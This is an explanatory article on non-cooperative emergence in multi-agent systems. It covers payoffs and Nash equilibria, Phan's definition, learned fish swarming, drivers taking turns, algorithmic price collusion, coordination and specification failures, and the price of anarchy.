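# Non-cooperative emergence in multi-agent systems: how self-interested behaviour produces collective losses

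## What non-cooperative emergence means

Non-cooperative emergence refers to collective patterns that arise when many individuals pursue their own ends and together do worse than they could have done. The usual example is a traffic jam, which every driver dislikes but helps to create. Panic buying is another. The term is recent and comes from research on learning programs, but economists, traffic scientists and crowd researchers have studied the phenomenon for decades under other names.

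Traffic jams beside road accidents are a simple example of self-interested behaviour producing a collective loss. In *On the Ecology of Micromotives*, the economist Schelling (1974) calculated the delay caused by drivers who slow down to look. By the time a driver reaches the scene, he has already lost ten minutes in the queue and cannot recover them. Looking takes only ten more seconds, so he looks. This also delays each of the sixty or so drivers behind him by ten seconds, or about ten minutes in all. Since everyone does the same, each driver loses ten seconds by looking and nine minutes and fifty seconds because the drivers ahead looked. Schelling supposed that the drivers might well vote to keep moving if they could vote as a body, but they cannot, and he called the jam "a bad result because there is no bargain".

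### Payoffs, equilibrium and welfare

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a driver, a shopper or a learning program. Its payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome serves that goal. When agents' payoffs neither fully coincide nor cancel out, the agents are in a general-sum game. For example, drivers on a motorway all want to avoid a crash, but they also compete for the same stretch of road.

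The prisoner's dilemma is the smallest general-sum game that has the drivers' problem. Two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can bind the other to a promise. In each cell below, A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. So A does better by defecting whatever B does. The same reasoning applies to B, so both defect and get 1 each. That outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone. Formally, if *s* is the set of everyone's choices and *u_i*(*s*) is agent *i*'s payoff, then *s* is an equilibrium when *u_i*(*s*) ≥ *u_i*(*s_i*′, *s_−i*) for every agent *i* and every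 alternative choice *s_i*′, where *s_−i* is the other agents' choices. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either agent could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting.

Social welfare is the sum of all agents' payoffs. It is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one exploits the other and 2 when both defect, so the equilibrium loses 4 of the 6 available points. The loss comes from an externality, which is a harm or benefit to others that an agent ignores when choosing. An agent who defects instead of cooperating gains 2 points and lowers the other's payoff by 3 if the other cooperates, or gains 1 and lowers it by 4 if the other defects. On the motorway, the externality is the ten minutes of delay that one driver's look causes, shared among the cars behind.

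A social dilemma is a game in which individually rational choices lead to an outcome worse for everyone than one they could reach together. The prisoner's dilemma has only two players, but larger groups can face the same problem. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) places the use of fresh water, fisheries, grazing land and irrigation systems in this class. In all of them, what one user takes is no longer available to the others.

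### Phan's definition

The term "non-cooperative emergence" comes from Phan's (2023) doctoral dissertation at LMU Munich, *Emergence and Resilience in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, where it is the title of a short section (6.3) near the end. Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn by trial and error in an environment they share with other learners, each adjusting its behaviour to collect more reward. Most of the dissertation concerns ways to make such programs cooperate, but in Section 6.3 Phan observes that not every emergent phenomenon improves social welfare. His examples are traffic jams and panic buying, in which individuals "act greedily regardless of others leading to worse social welfare than is possible". The section's one experiment concerns simulated fish that learn to swarm in front of a shark.

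The label is Phan's own, and other researchers rarely use it. Even Phan's research page, *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, uses "undesirable emergent behavior" and the tragedy of the commons instead. The label can also mislead because it implies a collective loss, while in game theory "non-cooperative" means only that agents cannot make binding agreements, however well they do. Axtell (2002), in *Non-Cooperative Dynamics of Multi-Agent Teams*, showed that agents in non-cooperative settings can voluntarily form coalitions and raise welfare by doing so.

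His sentence is a passing remark in a chapter on further topics, and it would be unfair to read it as a theorem. Still, anyone who wants to decide whether a given jam or shortage belongs under the name has to turn it into something one can check. It comes apart into four conditions:

1. Each agent acts on its own payoff.
2. No agent aims at the collective pattern.
3. Social welfare is lower than it would be under some feasible joint choice.
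4. The interaction of the agents' choices causes the shortfall.

The condition about aims comes from the word "emergence" and the one about causes from the words "leading to". The sentence states the other two conditions more or less directly, but its wording is least precise there.

### Greedy in two senses

"Greedily" can mean self-interestedly, as when an agent maximises its own payoff and ignores everyone else's. It can also mean short-sightedly, as when an agent takes the best immediate step without regard to what follows. Computer scientists often use the word in the short-sighted sense, without implying selfishness. In *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems* (a paper with the same title as Phan's web page), Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024) built two kinds of agent for a small grid world. One kind plans its route with a greedy rule for the travelling-salesperson problem, which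 builds a route from short next steps without guaranteeing that the whole route is short.

Phan uses "greedy" in both senses, self-interested and short-sighted, in his dissertation. In a passage about self-interested agents that exploit one another, he mentions self-driving cars that cause jams through "greedy navigation". A few lines after the definition, he describes a shark that "greedily hunts" whatever fish are close by, which is short-sighted. In the definition itself, the words "regardless of others" make self-interest the more likely meaning.

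Phan's formal set-up separates self-interest from short-sightedness. Each agent maximises its return, the sum *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + … of its rewards over time, where the discount factor *γ* lies between 0 and 1. An agent is self-interested if this sum includes only its own rewards, and short-sighted if *γ* is low. At 0 it cares only about the next reward, and near 1 it cares about distant rewards almost as much as present ones. An angler who has a pond to himself and empties it in one summer is short-sighted, and no other agent is involved. Ten anglers who share a pond may empty it even if they can all plan for next year, because each expects the others to take any fish he leaves. More foresight would save the first pond but might not save the second, and it makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

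An agent's payoff can include anything the agent cares about, so acting on it does not require a selfish character. A father who fills his trolley for a family of six is self-interested in this sense because his payoff leaves out the shoppers behind him in the queue.

### A pattern nobody aims at

Phan uses "emergence" to mean an effect that arises from the local interaction of several agents, without a central controller, and is more than the sum of its parts. That definition is sufficient here. For example, a traffic jam is a property of the road rather than of any one car, and it forms without anyone directing it.

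Schelling's book *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* is about patterns of this sort. *Convention, Social Order, and the Two Coordinations* (Klein, 1997) identifies two of its central themes. The first is that a large-scale pattern can appear without any design at that scale, and the second is that the people who produce the pattern sometimes find it unsatisfactory. The second theme separates a traffic jam from, for example, a footpath that walkers wear across a field.

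Agents can foresee a pattern without aiming to produce it. Phan remarks that agents are usually aware only of their local interaction and not of its global consequences. This is often true, but it cannot be part of the definition, because commuters know that the ring road will be full at half past eight and join the jam anyway. Lorry drivers who block a motorway in protest may produce the same queue, but theirs is not a case of non-cooperative emergence because they intend to cause it.

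Some authors set the bar for emergence higher. Altmann and colleagues report a philosophical definition on which an emergent property must be neither predictable from the parts nor reducible to them. By that standard the prisoner's dilemma contains no emergence at all, since anyone can read the outcome off the table. Their own formal definition is more useful for present purposes. Let *F* be a yes-or-no test of behaviour, *π*₁ to *π_N* the behaviour of the single agents, and *π* their behaviour together. A property is emergent when

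*F*(*π*) ≠ *F*(*π*₁) ∧ … ∧ *F*(*π_N*),

that is, when the verdict on the whole differs from the verdict one gets by testing the agents separately and requiring every one of them to pass. The worrying case is the one in which all the agents pass and the system fails. Two defectors fit it neatly: each has given the best possible reply to the other, and the total is the lowest in the table.

### Worse than what?

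The phrase "than is possible" needs a benchmark, and there are at least two candidates. One is the result an all-knowing planner who controls every agent could achieve. *Models of Paradoxical Coincident Cost Degradation in Noncooperative Networks* calls a version of this the "overall optimum", the result if a single organisation controlled the entire network. The other is the best result the agents could achieve by choosing their behaviour jointly, using only the information they actually have.

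Agents can do much worse than an all-knowing planner even when none of them is self-interested. Suppose that every morning a fallen tree blocks one of two roads, each equally likely, and nobody can tell which before setting out. A driver who picks the blocked road loses an hour. The planner would send all 100 drivers down the open road, and no one would lose any time. Drivers who can't see the tree lose 50 hours between them on an average morning, even if they cooperate fully. Comparing them with the planner therefore blames self-interest for a loss caused by ignorance. *Worst-case Equilibria*, the paper by Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou behind the measure now known as the price of anarchy, aims to measure the loss caused by a lack of coordination separately from losses caused by missing information or limited computing power.

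Phan does not specify a benchmark in section 6.3, but his background chapter suggests one. There, a joint policy consists of local policies, each of which maps an agent's own history of observations and actions to its next action. The optimal joint policy is the one with the highest expected social welfare. If "possible" in section 6.3 has this sense, the comparison is with well-coordinated agents who know no more than the real ones do. This benchmark makes a loss harder to establish, but it is probably fairer.

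Any comparison with a feasible alternative must also subtract the resources needed to achieve it. In the prisoner's dilemma above, an enforcer who took 5 points to guarantee mutual cooperation would leave the pair with 1 point between them, less than the 2 they get by defecting. Social welfare therefore has to be measured by adding up payoffs, not just by counting cooperators. The same problem arises in models of how cooperation evolves. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) analyses rewards and punishments from peers and institutions, and finds that they can produce a high level of cooperation while reducing social welfare.

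Adding up payoffs has its own weakness, because the total can hide who loses. In the prisoner's dilemma, exploitation has a total payoff of 5, only one point less than mutual cooperation, although one agent gets nothing. If the lone defector's payoff rises from 5 to 7, exploitation becomes the welfare optimum, and few people would want to say that two agents who cooperate with each other fall short of it.

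Phan's definition depends on total welfare, so it also covers cases in which one party benefits from the behaviour that causes the loss. If an upstream farmer draws as much water as he likes, he gets 6 and the farmer below him gets 1. If he drew less, they would get 4 and 5 respectively. His self-interest reduces total welfare from 9 to 7, which satisfies the definition. Yet this is not a social dilemma in the sense given earlier, because the upstream farmer prefers things as they are. Non-cooperative emergence, taken literally, is thus the wider notion, covering both losses that everybody suffers and losses that one group imposes on another. These call for rather different politics, since the drivers at the accident would vote for a rule against slowing down, but the upstream farmer would vote against a quota.

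It also matters whose payoffs are included in the sum. In the fish experiment, Phan judges the swarm by how long the fish live and doesn't count what the shark eats. That seems reasonable for a study of fish, but the choice is harder for a market, where there is a case for including both buyers and sellers.

### Whether the interaction is to blame

Phan distinguishes external disturbances, such as earthquakes, which happen whatever the agents do, from internal ones, which the agents cause. Only a shortfall with an internal cause can satisfy the condition about causes, but the two kinds often mix. For example, snow can halve a road's capacity, and the drivers' choices can then slow traffic further.

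It is harder to tell whether self-interest causes the loss. One test is to imagine that the agents have the same information and abilities, but each cares about the sum of all payoffs rather than its own. If the loss disappears, self-interest was the cause. In the prisoner's dilemma, it does disappear. If the other agent cooperates, the total is 6 when this agent cooperates and 5 when it defects. If the other defects, the total is 5 when this agent cooperates and 2 when it defects. An agent that values the total therefore cooperates in either case.

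The loss would often remain even if the agents were not self-interested. Schelling describes travellers who had no signal to show whose turn it was. Even the courteous ones lost time waiting for each other, and some travellers collided because they mistook whose turn it was. Phan reports a similar problem in machine learning. Programs that all receive the same team reward, and so have no private interests, can still settle into poor joint behaviour, especially in large groups, because the shared reward doesn't show how much each program's actions contributed to it.

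A bad equilibrium is not, by itself, evidence of selfishness. Suppose two agents each receive 10 if both choose left, 5 if both choose right, and nothing if they differ. Once both have settled on right, neither can gain by switching alone, so they are in a Nash equilibrium where each receives half of what they could have, although their interests coincide completely. In games with a shared reward, the optimum is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium need not be the optimum, so Phan's background chapter is only half right to treat the two as equivalent.

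Altmann and colleagues trace the problem to another source, the way designers set agents' goals. A designer who cannot program a goal for the whole system directly writes a separate goal for each agent, and these may not fully capture the original goal. In one of their grid worlds, two agents have to pass each other through a bottleneck to reach targets in opposite rooms. Each agent loses a point per step and earns 50 for a target, and each plans its route without taking account of the other. Both may do exactly what their instructions require and still get in each other's way. The agents are self-interested in a narrow sense, but the designer chose their interests and could have given them others.

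### Losses in equilibrium and outside it

Phan's definition does not mention equilibrium, and it covers two quite different situations. The first is an equilibrium loss, which is welfare lost in a state where no agent can do better by changing its behaviour alone. Mutual defection and the jam at the accident are both examples. Suppose a driver thinks a look at the accident is worth a minute's delay. Looking delays him by only ten seconds, so he gains the equivalent of fifty seconds, whatever the others do. When everybody looks, each driver is delayed ten minutes for a look worth one, and is nine minutes worse off than if all had driven on. A driver who alone kept his eyes on the road would still be delayed by the others and would miss the look.

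Loss outside equilibrium is welfare lost while some agent could still gain by changing its own behaviour. Suppose 100 drivers choose each morning between a north road and a south road, and the trip takes as many minutes as there are cars on the chosen road. On Monday they all take the north road and spend 100 minutes each. They notice that the south road was empty, so on Tuesday they all take that and again spend 100 minutes each. If this pattern continues, they spend a total of 10,000 driver-minutes a day. An even split would take 5,000, the lowest possible total, and it would also be an equilibrium, since a driver who switched would face 51 minutes instead of 50. The entire loss therefore comes from never reaching equilibrium.

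Self-interest doesn't cause this crowding either. Drivers who cared only about total travel time, but expected today's traffic to look like yesterday's, would also crowd onto the road that was empty yesterday. They need a better forecast, or some way to avoid all reacting at once. A forecast wouldn't help the drivers at the accident, because they already know what the others will do.

Learning programs can show either kind of loss. Under independent learning, each program improves its own payoff and treats the others as part of its environment. Because the others are also learning, that environment keeps changing, and Phan notes that this removes any guarantee that the learners will settle. Yamaguchi (2025), in *Emergent Coordination And Phase Structure In Independent Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran such learners in environments of different size and crowding and found three regimes: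 one coordinated and stable, one fragile, and one jammed or disordered. Yamaguchi measured how often the agents succeeded in each run and how much the errors in their reward predictions varied. The second measure bears on equilibrium, since agents whose predictions keep going wrong have probably not settled. Steady predictions do not prove equilibrium, though, because a learner may predict its rewards accurately without ever having tried the action that would have given it a higher reward.

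## How it differs from emergent cooperation, collusion and coordination failure

Emergent cooperation occurs when self-interested agents arrive at behaviour that raises social welfare without anyone imposing it on them. Two self-interested agents who play a prisoner's dilemma once will both defect, but people who face the same partner hundreds of times often do better. An observer can easily confuse emergent cooperation with non-cooperative emergence, because a swarm or a steady price looks orderly whether or not it harms the agents.

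### Drivers who learn to take turns

In *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns* (2005), Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues had pairs of people choose between a freeway and a side road in a computer laboratory, and scored each round in points.

| | B takes the freeway | B takes the side road |
|---|---|---|
| A takes the freeway | 0, 0 | 300, −100 |
| A takes the side road | −100, 300 | −200, −200 |

The freeway is the better choice whatever the other driver does, so in equilibrium both drivers take it and score 0. Their combined score is highest, at 200, when they take different roads, but the driver on the side road then loses 100. In a single round, no outcome is better for both drivers than 0 each, so the game is not a social dilemma. It becomes one when the drivers meet repeatedly, because they can then average 100 points each by swapping roads every round.

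Twenty-four pairs played about 300 rounds each. The experimenters explained the payoffs and told players that everyone could average 100 points per round with "variable, situation-dependent decisions". Players received one cent per 100 points, so 300 rounds of perfect turn-taking would earn each of them three euros. In the first 50 rounds, most players earned close to nothing, as the equilibrium predicts. Between rounds 250 and 300, the most common average was about 100 points. Seventeen of the 24 pairs had settled into lasting turn-taking.

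Turn-taking took so long to start because one driver has to leave the freeway first. That driver loses 100 points, gives the other 300, and gets nothing back unless the other leaves in the next round. The pattern is fragile even once it has started. Over two rounds, a driver who takes turns earns 200, but one who stays on the freeway for both earns 300, while the partner loses 100. The partner can then punish him by staying on the freeway too, which brings both back to zero. Repetition makes that threat possible, which is why turn-taking can benefit people who care only about their own points. But in one pair, a player broke the pattern for extra profit and the other kept alternating without retaliating.

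The pairs that succeeded were mostly the ones that experimented. How players reacted to gains and losses made little difference, but it mattered a great deal how often they changed roads after a round in which both had earned zero. Helbing and colleagues derived a formula for the waiting time. Suppose that, before cooperation starts, player *l* changes roads in a fraction *r_l* of the rounds. The expected number of rounds until *N* players happen to swap roads in the right way is

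*T* = 2^*N* · ((*N*/2)!)² / *N*! · 1/(*r*₁ *r*₂ … *r_N*).

If each player changes roads in one round out of five, the first lucky swap takes an average of 50 rounds with two players and about 1,670 with four, and it may not last.

In the experiments with four players, inexperienced groups rarely reached turn-taking within 300 rounds. They also had no good way to punish anyone, since crowding back onto the freeway hurts all four. But when the experimenters combined two pairs who had already learned to take turns, the new group cooperated quickly every time. So players found it hard to invent the pattern but fairly easy to coordinate once they knew it. The question only makes sense for small groups, because in this model the equilibrium division of traffic approaches the best division as the number of drivers grows.

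Seventeen out of 24 probably overstates how well people would do unaided, since the hint about variable decisions raised the rate of road changes by 75 per cent compared with control experiments. Turn-taking doesn't require goodwill, though. Helbing and colleagues also simulated drivers who remember how they last responded to a situation and switch to the other response if the last one gave a lower payoff than their recent average. These simulated drivers learned to take turns, but only when there was a small chance of random changes. The researchers still thought spontaneous turn-taking unlikely on real roads, where conditions change long before drivers could learn it.

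### Fish that learn to swarm

Phan's own example of non-cooperative emergence is much harder to classify. It comes from two studies of simulated fish that he co-wrote. The earlier one, *Emergent Escape-based Flocking Behavior using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Phan and colleagues, 2019), put ten fish and a shark in a square whose edges wrap round, so that a fish leaving on the right comes back on the left. A fish received +1 for every step it survived, −1000 when the shark caught it, and nothing for staying near other fish.

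The shark did not learn. It normally swam as fast as the fish, with occasional bursts of speed so that they could not outrun it forever. If several fish were within a certain distance, it picked one at random and chased it for a while before choosing again. Otherwise it headed for the nearest fish. A fish alone near the shark was therefore certain to be the next target, while a fish with four others close by had a one-in-five chance.

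Only one fish learned at a time, and after each episode the program copied its behaviour to all the others. An episode ended when the shark caught the learner or after 10,000 steps. The fish came to swim in groups much like those in "Boids", a standard simulation in which each animal follows built-in rules for staying close to its neighbours and heading the same way. When the experimenters pinned the shark to one spot, the fish still gathered as far from it as they could get and circled round each other, so they were not merely fleeing in the same direction. The learning program used a discount factor of 0.999999, which gave distant rewards almost full weight, so the fish were not greedy in the short-sighted sense either.

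Under a much simpler rule called TurnAway, a fish turns its back on the shark and ignores all other fish. Surprisingly, fish that followed this rule lived longer than the swarming ones, and the shark caught fewer fish overall. To explain why learning had missed such a simple improvement, Hahn and colleagues hypothesized that the swarm is a Nash equilibrium, like mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma, because a fish that leaves while all the others swarm is easy prey.

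Hahn, Phan and colleagues tested this a year later in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Swarms* (2020). They mixed the two kinds of behaviour among ten fish in the original area and measured how many steps fish of each kind survived. The table gives some of their results. The last column is the average over all ten fish, worked out from the other columns.

| Fish fleeing alone | Fish swarming | Survival when fleeing | Survival when swarming | Average of all ten |
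|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – | 517 | 517 |
| 1 | 9 | 415 | 561 | 546 |
| 3 | 7 | 530 | 611 | 587 |
| 5 | 5 | 620 | 619 | 620 |
| 6 | 4 | 642 | 614 | 631 |
| 7 | 3 | 619 | 610 | 616 |
| 10 | 0 | 183 | – | 183 |

When all ten fish are in the swarm, one that leaves cuts its own survival from 517 steps to 415, so none has a reason to leave and the swarm is an equilibrium. But its departure raises the survival of each of the other nine from 517 to 561. By staying, a fish therefore gains 102 steps for itself and reduces the others' combined survival by 396. This is the same kind of externality as the driver's look at the accident, and it explains how a swarm can look cooperative when each fish stays with the group only because its neighbours may be eaten in its place.

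The average is highest when six fish flee and four swarm. A full swarm averages 114 fewer steps per fish than that mixture, a loss of 18 per cent. Fish that cared about the total would leave the swarm one by one until six had gone, because each of those departures raises the total. By the test from the previous section, self-interest causes the loss.

However, Hahn and colleagues found another equilibrium, with seven fish fleeing and three swarming, where all ten live longer than they do in the full swarm. One fish leaving the swarm cannot move the group to this equilibrium, but five leaving together could. None of the five would then gain by returning, and the others would gain by leaving until seven had left. Fish at this equilibrium survive 616 steps on average, only about 15 fewer than in the best mixture, so most of the loss in the full swarm comes from being in the worse of two equilibria.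 The full swarm is therefore partly a coordination failure among agents whose interests conflict mainly over who should leave first.

### What remains of the fish result

The 2020 figures also undermine the comparison that started the inquiry. With ten fish in the original area, a population that only fled survived 183 steps, about a third as long as the full swarm. Fleeing did better when the researchers put more fish into the same area, and clearly better in an area with sides twice as long. The swarming fish had learned with ten fish in the small area, and the researchers did not retrain them for the new conditions. *Towards Ecosystem Management from Greedy Reinforcement Learning in a Predator-Prey Setting* (Ritz, Hohnstein and colleagues, 2020), which shares several authors with the fish studies, attributes the advantage of fleeing to this transfer into a scaled-up setting.

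The program copied one fish's behaviour to all the others, which largely explains why learning "missed" the simple rule. It could only produce ten swarming fish or ten fleeing ones, and it found the option that was nearly three times better. Mixed populations do better still, but the program could not produce them, so the loss comes from both the training method and the self-interest of the fish.

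The study still supports a narrower claim, that in the original setting a swarm no single fish has reason to leave survives for less time than a mixed population would. Even this claim calls for some caution, because Hahn and colleagues compared only two fixed behaviours, and a fish free to try others might find a better way out of the swarm. Fish that the shark had caught re-entered at the most crowded spot, which may have affected the survival times. The equilibrium at seven and three rests on a difference of only five steps, 619 against 614. But the gap that deters fish from leaving the full swarm, 517 against 415, is much wider, and so is the gain from mixing. The fish can therefore reasonably serve as an example of non-cooperative emergence, provided that nobody claims they would all be safer if each fled.

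### Other herds and swarms

Biologists had the idea of a selfish swarm long before this. In *Geometry for the Selfish Herd*, Hamilton (1971) imagined frogs sitting round the edge of a pond where a snake lives. The snake surfaces at a random point and takes the nearest frog. Each frog's "domain of danger" is the stretch of bank closer to it than to any other frog, and its length is half the distance between the frog's two neighbours. A frog whose neighbours are 40 centimetres apart has a domain of 20 centimetres. If it hops into a six-centimetre gap between two other frogs, its domain shrinks to three centimetres. Every frog has the same reason to hop, so they end up in heaps.

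The snake still eats one frog. Hopping only moves the danger from some frogs to others, so if it takes no effort, the total loss is unchanged. Hamilton's herd, in this simplest form, is therefore selfish but is not an example of non-cooperative emergence, which requires total welfare to fall. The simulated fish do meet that requirement, because their arrangement also changes how often the shark succeeds.

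Swarming can also emerge when the predator has no built-in weakness against crowds. In *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors*, Li, Li and Zhao (2023) had three predators and ten prey learn at the same time. A prey agent lost a point when a predator touched it, and the predator gained one. After 2,000 episodes, the average distance between nearest neighbours had fallen from 22 to about 19 per cent of the size of the environment. A measure of how well neighbours' headings agreed had risen from 0.65, roughly what random headings would give, to 0.82. The prey kept aligning with each other even when the experimenters removed the predators. These measurements describe only the shape of the group. Without knowing whether the prey would have done better by scattering, we cannot tell whether this swarm was cooperative.

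*Foraging Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), from the same group at LMU Munich, studies swarms with no predator. According to Phan's research page, each agent independently searches for a target and follows it while seeing only part of its surroundings. An agent that has lost sight of the target may find it again by staying near agents that still see it, and this can be harmless to those agents if the target cannot be used up. If the target were a patch of food that the first arrivals ate, the same crowding might leave most of the agents without any.

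Behaviour can also look considerate when there is nobody to cooperate with. Ritz and colleagues trained a single shark that earned 10 points for every fish it caught, in a tank where surviving fish reproduced. It learned to spare the last fish until there were more. This served its own interest, because it would have more fish to catch later and no other shark could take them first.

### Collusion

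Colluding agents cooperate with each other in a way that harms outsiders, whereas the route-choice pairs' cooperation harmed nobody. Suppose two shops buy flasks for £4 each and face four customers, who value a flask at £10, £8, £6 and £4. Competition brings the price down to £4, so the shops make no profit and the customers gain £12 between them. If both shops charge £8, they sell two flasks and share a profit of £8, while the customers' gain falls to £2. The total gain falls from £12 to £10 because the customer who values a flask at £6 no longer buys one.

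For the shops, this resembles a solved prisoner's dilemma. Each would like to undercut the other, but both do better if neither does. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes how learning programs can reach this outcome without instructions to collude. In an experiment it recounts, Calvano and colleagues (2020) had programs set prices in a simulated market with two sellers, each learning only from its own profits. Prices rose above the competitive level. If one program cut its price, the other punished it, and both later returned to the high price. The threat of punishment works much like the one on the freeway.

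*Failure Modes of Deep Multi-Agent RL in Asynchronous Pricing* (2026) measures how strongly pricing programs can collude and how much the timing of their moves matters. On the usual index for such markets, 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level. Programs that set their prices simultaneously reached 0.69. When they changed prices at separate, random times, collusion fell by 48 per cent, and when they also saw each other's prices with a delay, the index fell as low as 0.28. However, longer delays did not always reduce collusion, and learning became unstable when prices changed very often.

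*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) reports that much simpler pricing programs can also produce high prices, without threats or punishment, by fitting a wrong model of demand and then choosing the best price under that model. Some economists would hesitate to call this collusion, but *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) uses "algorithmic collusion" broadly, for independent programs in a competitive market that learn to charge more than the competitive price. The current legal theory of collusion is narrower and, according to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), concentrates on explicit agreements, which such programs never make.

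*Who Leads and Who Collects* also cites evidence from a real market, a 2024 study of German petrol stations. The study found that where two firms competed, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not after only one had. This fits the idea that the programs' interaction raises prices, but margins alone cannot show whether the programs used threats or made compatible mistakes.

Learned collusion meets Phan's definition if buyers' payoffs count, because each seller pursues its own profit, no program needs to aim at the high price, and total welfare falls. If only the sellers' payoffs count, it is emergent cooperation. Collusion is treated separately because it needs a different remedy. Drivers in a jam would gain from cooperating better, but better cooperation among sellers would hurt buyers further, so the usual remedy is more competition. However, *Algorithmic Collusion of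 Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) finds that where sellers also pay for advertising, collusion can either help or harm consumers, depending on whether its effect on costs or on revenue is stronger.

### Coordination failure

Agents can also get less than they could have when no agent can gain at another's expense. Claus and Boutilier (1998) studied such cases in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. In one of their games, two agents each pick one of three actions, and both receive the same number of points.

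| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| A picks 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| A picks 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best result is 11, but suppose that neither agent knows yet what the other will do, and each tries actions at random. For A, actions 1 and 2 then each average about −6, and action 3 averages about 2. Action 3 also has the best average for B, so both choose it and receive 5. A then notices that action 2 would give 6 against B's action 3, and switches. B can then raise the result to 7 by also choosing action 2. They stop there, and if either agent tried action 1 alone, both would receive −30.

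The outcome with a payoff of seven is a Nash equilibrium but falls four points short of the optimum, so it is another counterexample to Phan's claim that Nash equilibrium and the optimum are the same in cooperative games. The agents stay there because moving alone is risky.

Replacing these agents with more generous ones would change nothing, because both receive the same reward. They need a way to change their behaviour together, for example by talking beforehand. In practice, it is hard to tell such a case from one of self-interest, because in both an observer sees agents who have settled into a behaviour and do not change it. The full swarm of fish has elements of both.

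### Specification failure

The agents in the coordination game have the right goal, but agents may not when a designer has split one goal for the whole system into separate goals for each agent. Altmann and colleagues, who trace emergence in general to this mismatch between the system's goal and the agents' goals, distinguish two possible failures. An agent may fail to learn what its own specification requires, a familiar problem in machine learning that can happen even with a single agent. Or the designer may lose part of the goal when dividing it, so that agents can fail together even if each does exactly as instructed.

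In their example, two agents move on a grid with coins arranged along a quarter circle. The designer wants them to collect all the coins in as few steps as possible, and instructs each agent to take the shortest route to the nearest coin without considering the other agent. The left-hand agent starts equally far from the coin at the top left and the one at the bottom right. If it chooses the bottom right, the other agent, which is closer, gets there first. The left-hand agent then heads for the next coin, and the other agent beats it there too. In a layout with five coins, one agent collected all five in 20 steps while the other trailed behind and collected none.

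Either agent would have done its job if tested alone, but together they waste half their effort. Self-interest is a poor explanation, because the trailing agent loses a point for every step and never gets the 50 points for a coin. Going to the top left would have been better for it as well as for the system. It was following a rule that works badly when another agent is present, so the welfare was lost outside equilibrium.

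Altmann and colleagues repaired the rule without giving either agent complete information. For agents that plan their routes, they made the cost of a step depend slightly on its position on the grid, which broke the tie in favour of the upper coin. For agents that learn, they increased the estimated distance to a coin if the other agent stood in the way. The left-hand agent then took the two upper coins and the other took the remaining three. Both types of agent had shown unwanted behaviour in 15 of 20 random layouts with two to 12 coins, and the repairs saved at least four steps on average. These are toy problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the repair can fail when the agents' paths cross only just before a coin. Unlike a toll or a promise, the repair changed the agents' instructions and did not require any agent to give anything up.

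The table sorts these cases by who loses and by whether the agents' interests conflict.

| Case | Example | Whose welfare falls | Do interests conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent cooperation | Pairs taking turns on the freeway | Nobody's | Yes, over who gets the freeway in each round |
| Non-cooperative emergence | Drivers slowing to look at an accident | The drivers' own | Yes, each gains by delaying those behind |
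| Non-cooperative emergence, with a coordination problem | Ten fish in one swarm | All ten fish's | Partly, mainly over who leaves first |
| Selfish herd, simplest form | Frogs crowding together | Some frogs' (others gain as much) | Yes, completely |
| Collusion | Programs that learn to charge high prices | Usually the buyers' | Yes, between sellers and buyers, and over undercutting |
| Coordination failure | Two agents stuck at 7 instead of 11 | Both agents' | No |
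| Specification failure | One agent trailing another from coin to coin | The designer's and the trailing agent's | Only through the rewards that the designer chose |

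## Measuring the loss of welfare: the price of anarchy

The price of anarchy measures the loss from self-interested behaviour as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou proposed the ratio in *Worst-case Equilibria* (1999), and Papadimitriou named it in 2001, according to *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games* (2019). A ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is optimal, and a ratio of 1.5 means that it costs 50% more than the optimum. When agents receive benefits instead of paying costs, the ratio is the highest possible total benefit divided by the total benefit of the worst equilibrium, so it still cannot fall below 1.

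The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead of the worst. The prisoner's dilemma has only one equilibrium, so with the payoffs given earlier, both ratios are 6/2, or 3. For the ten simulated fish, measured by average survival, the price of anarchy was 1.22 (the full swarm) and the price of stability was 1.02 (the better equilibrium).

Even the best equilibrium can be far worse than the optimum. *Synergistic Traffic Assignment* (2025) models travellers who lower each other's costs by sharing a resource, as bus passengers do. The optimum may require all of them to use the same resource, but any one of them may leave it for a slightly cheaper alternative. In this model, there is no upper limit on the price of anarchy or on the price of stability, which compares the best equilibrium with the optimum.

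### Pigou's two roads

The standard example goes back to the economist Pigou in 1920. Two roads lead from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes one hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours when a share *x* of the drivers use it, so it is quicker than the wide road unless everyone is on it. All the drivers therefore end up on the narrow road, and the average trip takes one hour.

A planner who could assign drivers to roads would minimise the average time, which is

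*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = 1 − *x* + *x*².

The average trip is shortest at *x* = ½, where it takes ¾ of an hour. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by ¾, or 4/3.

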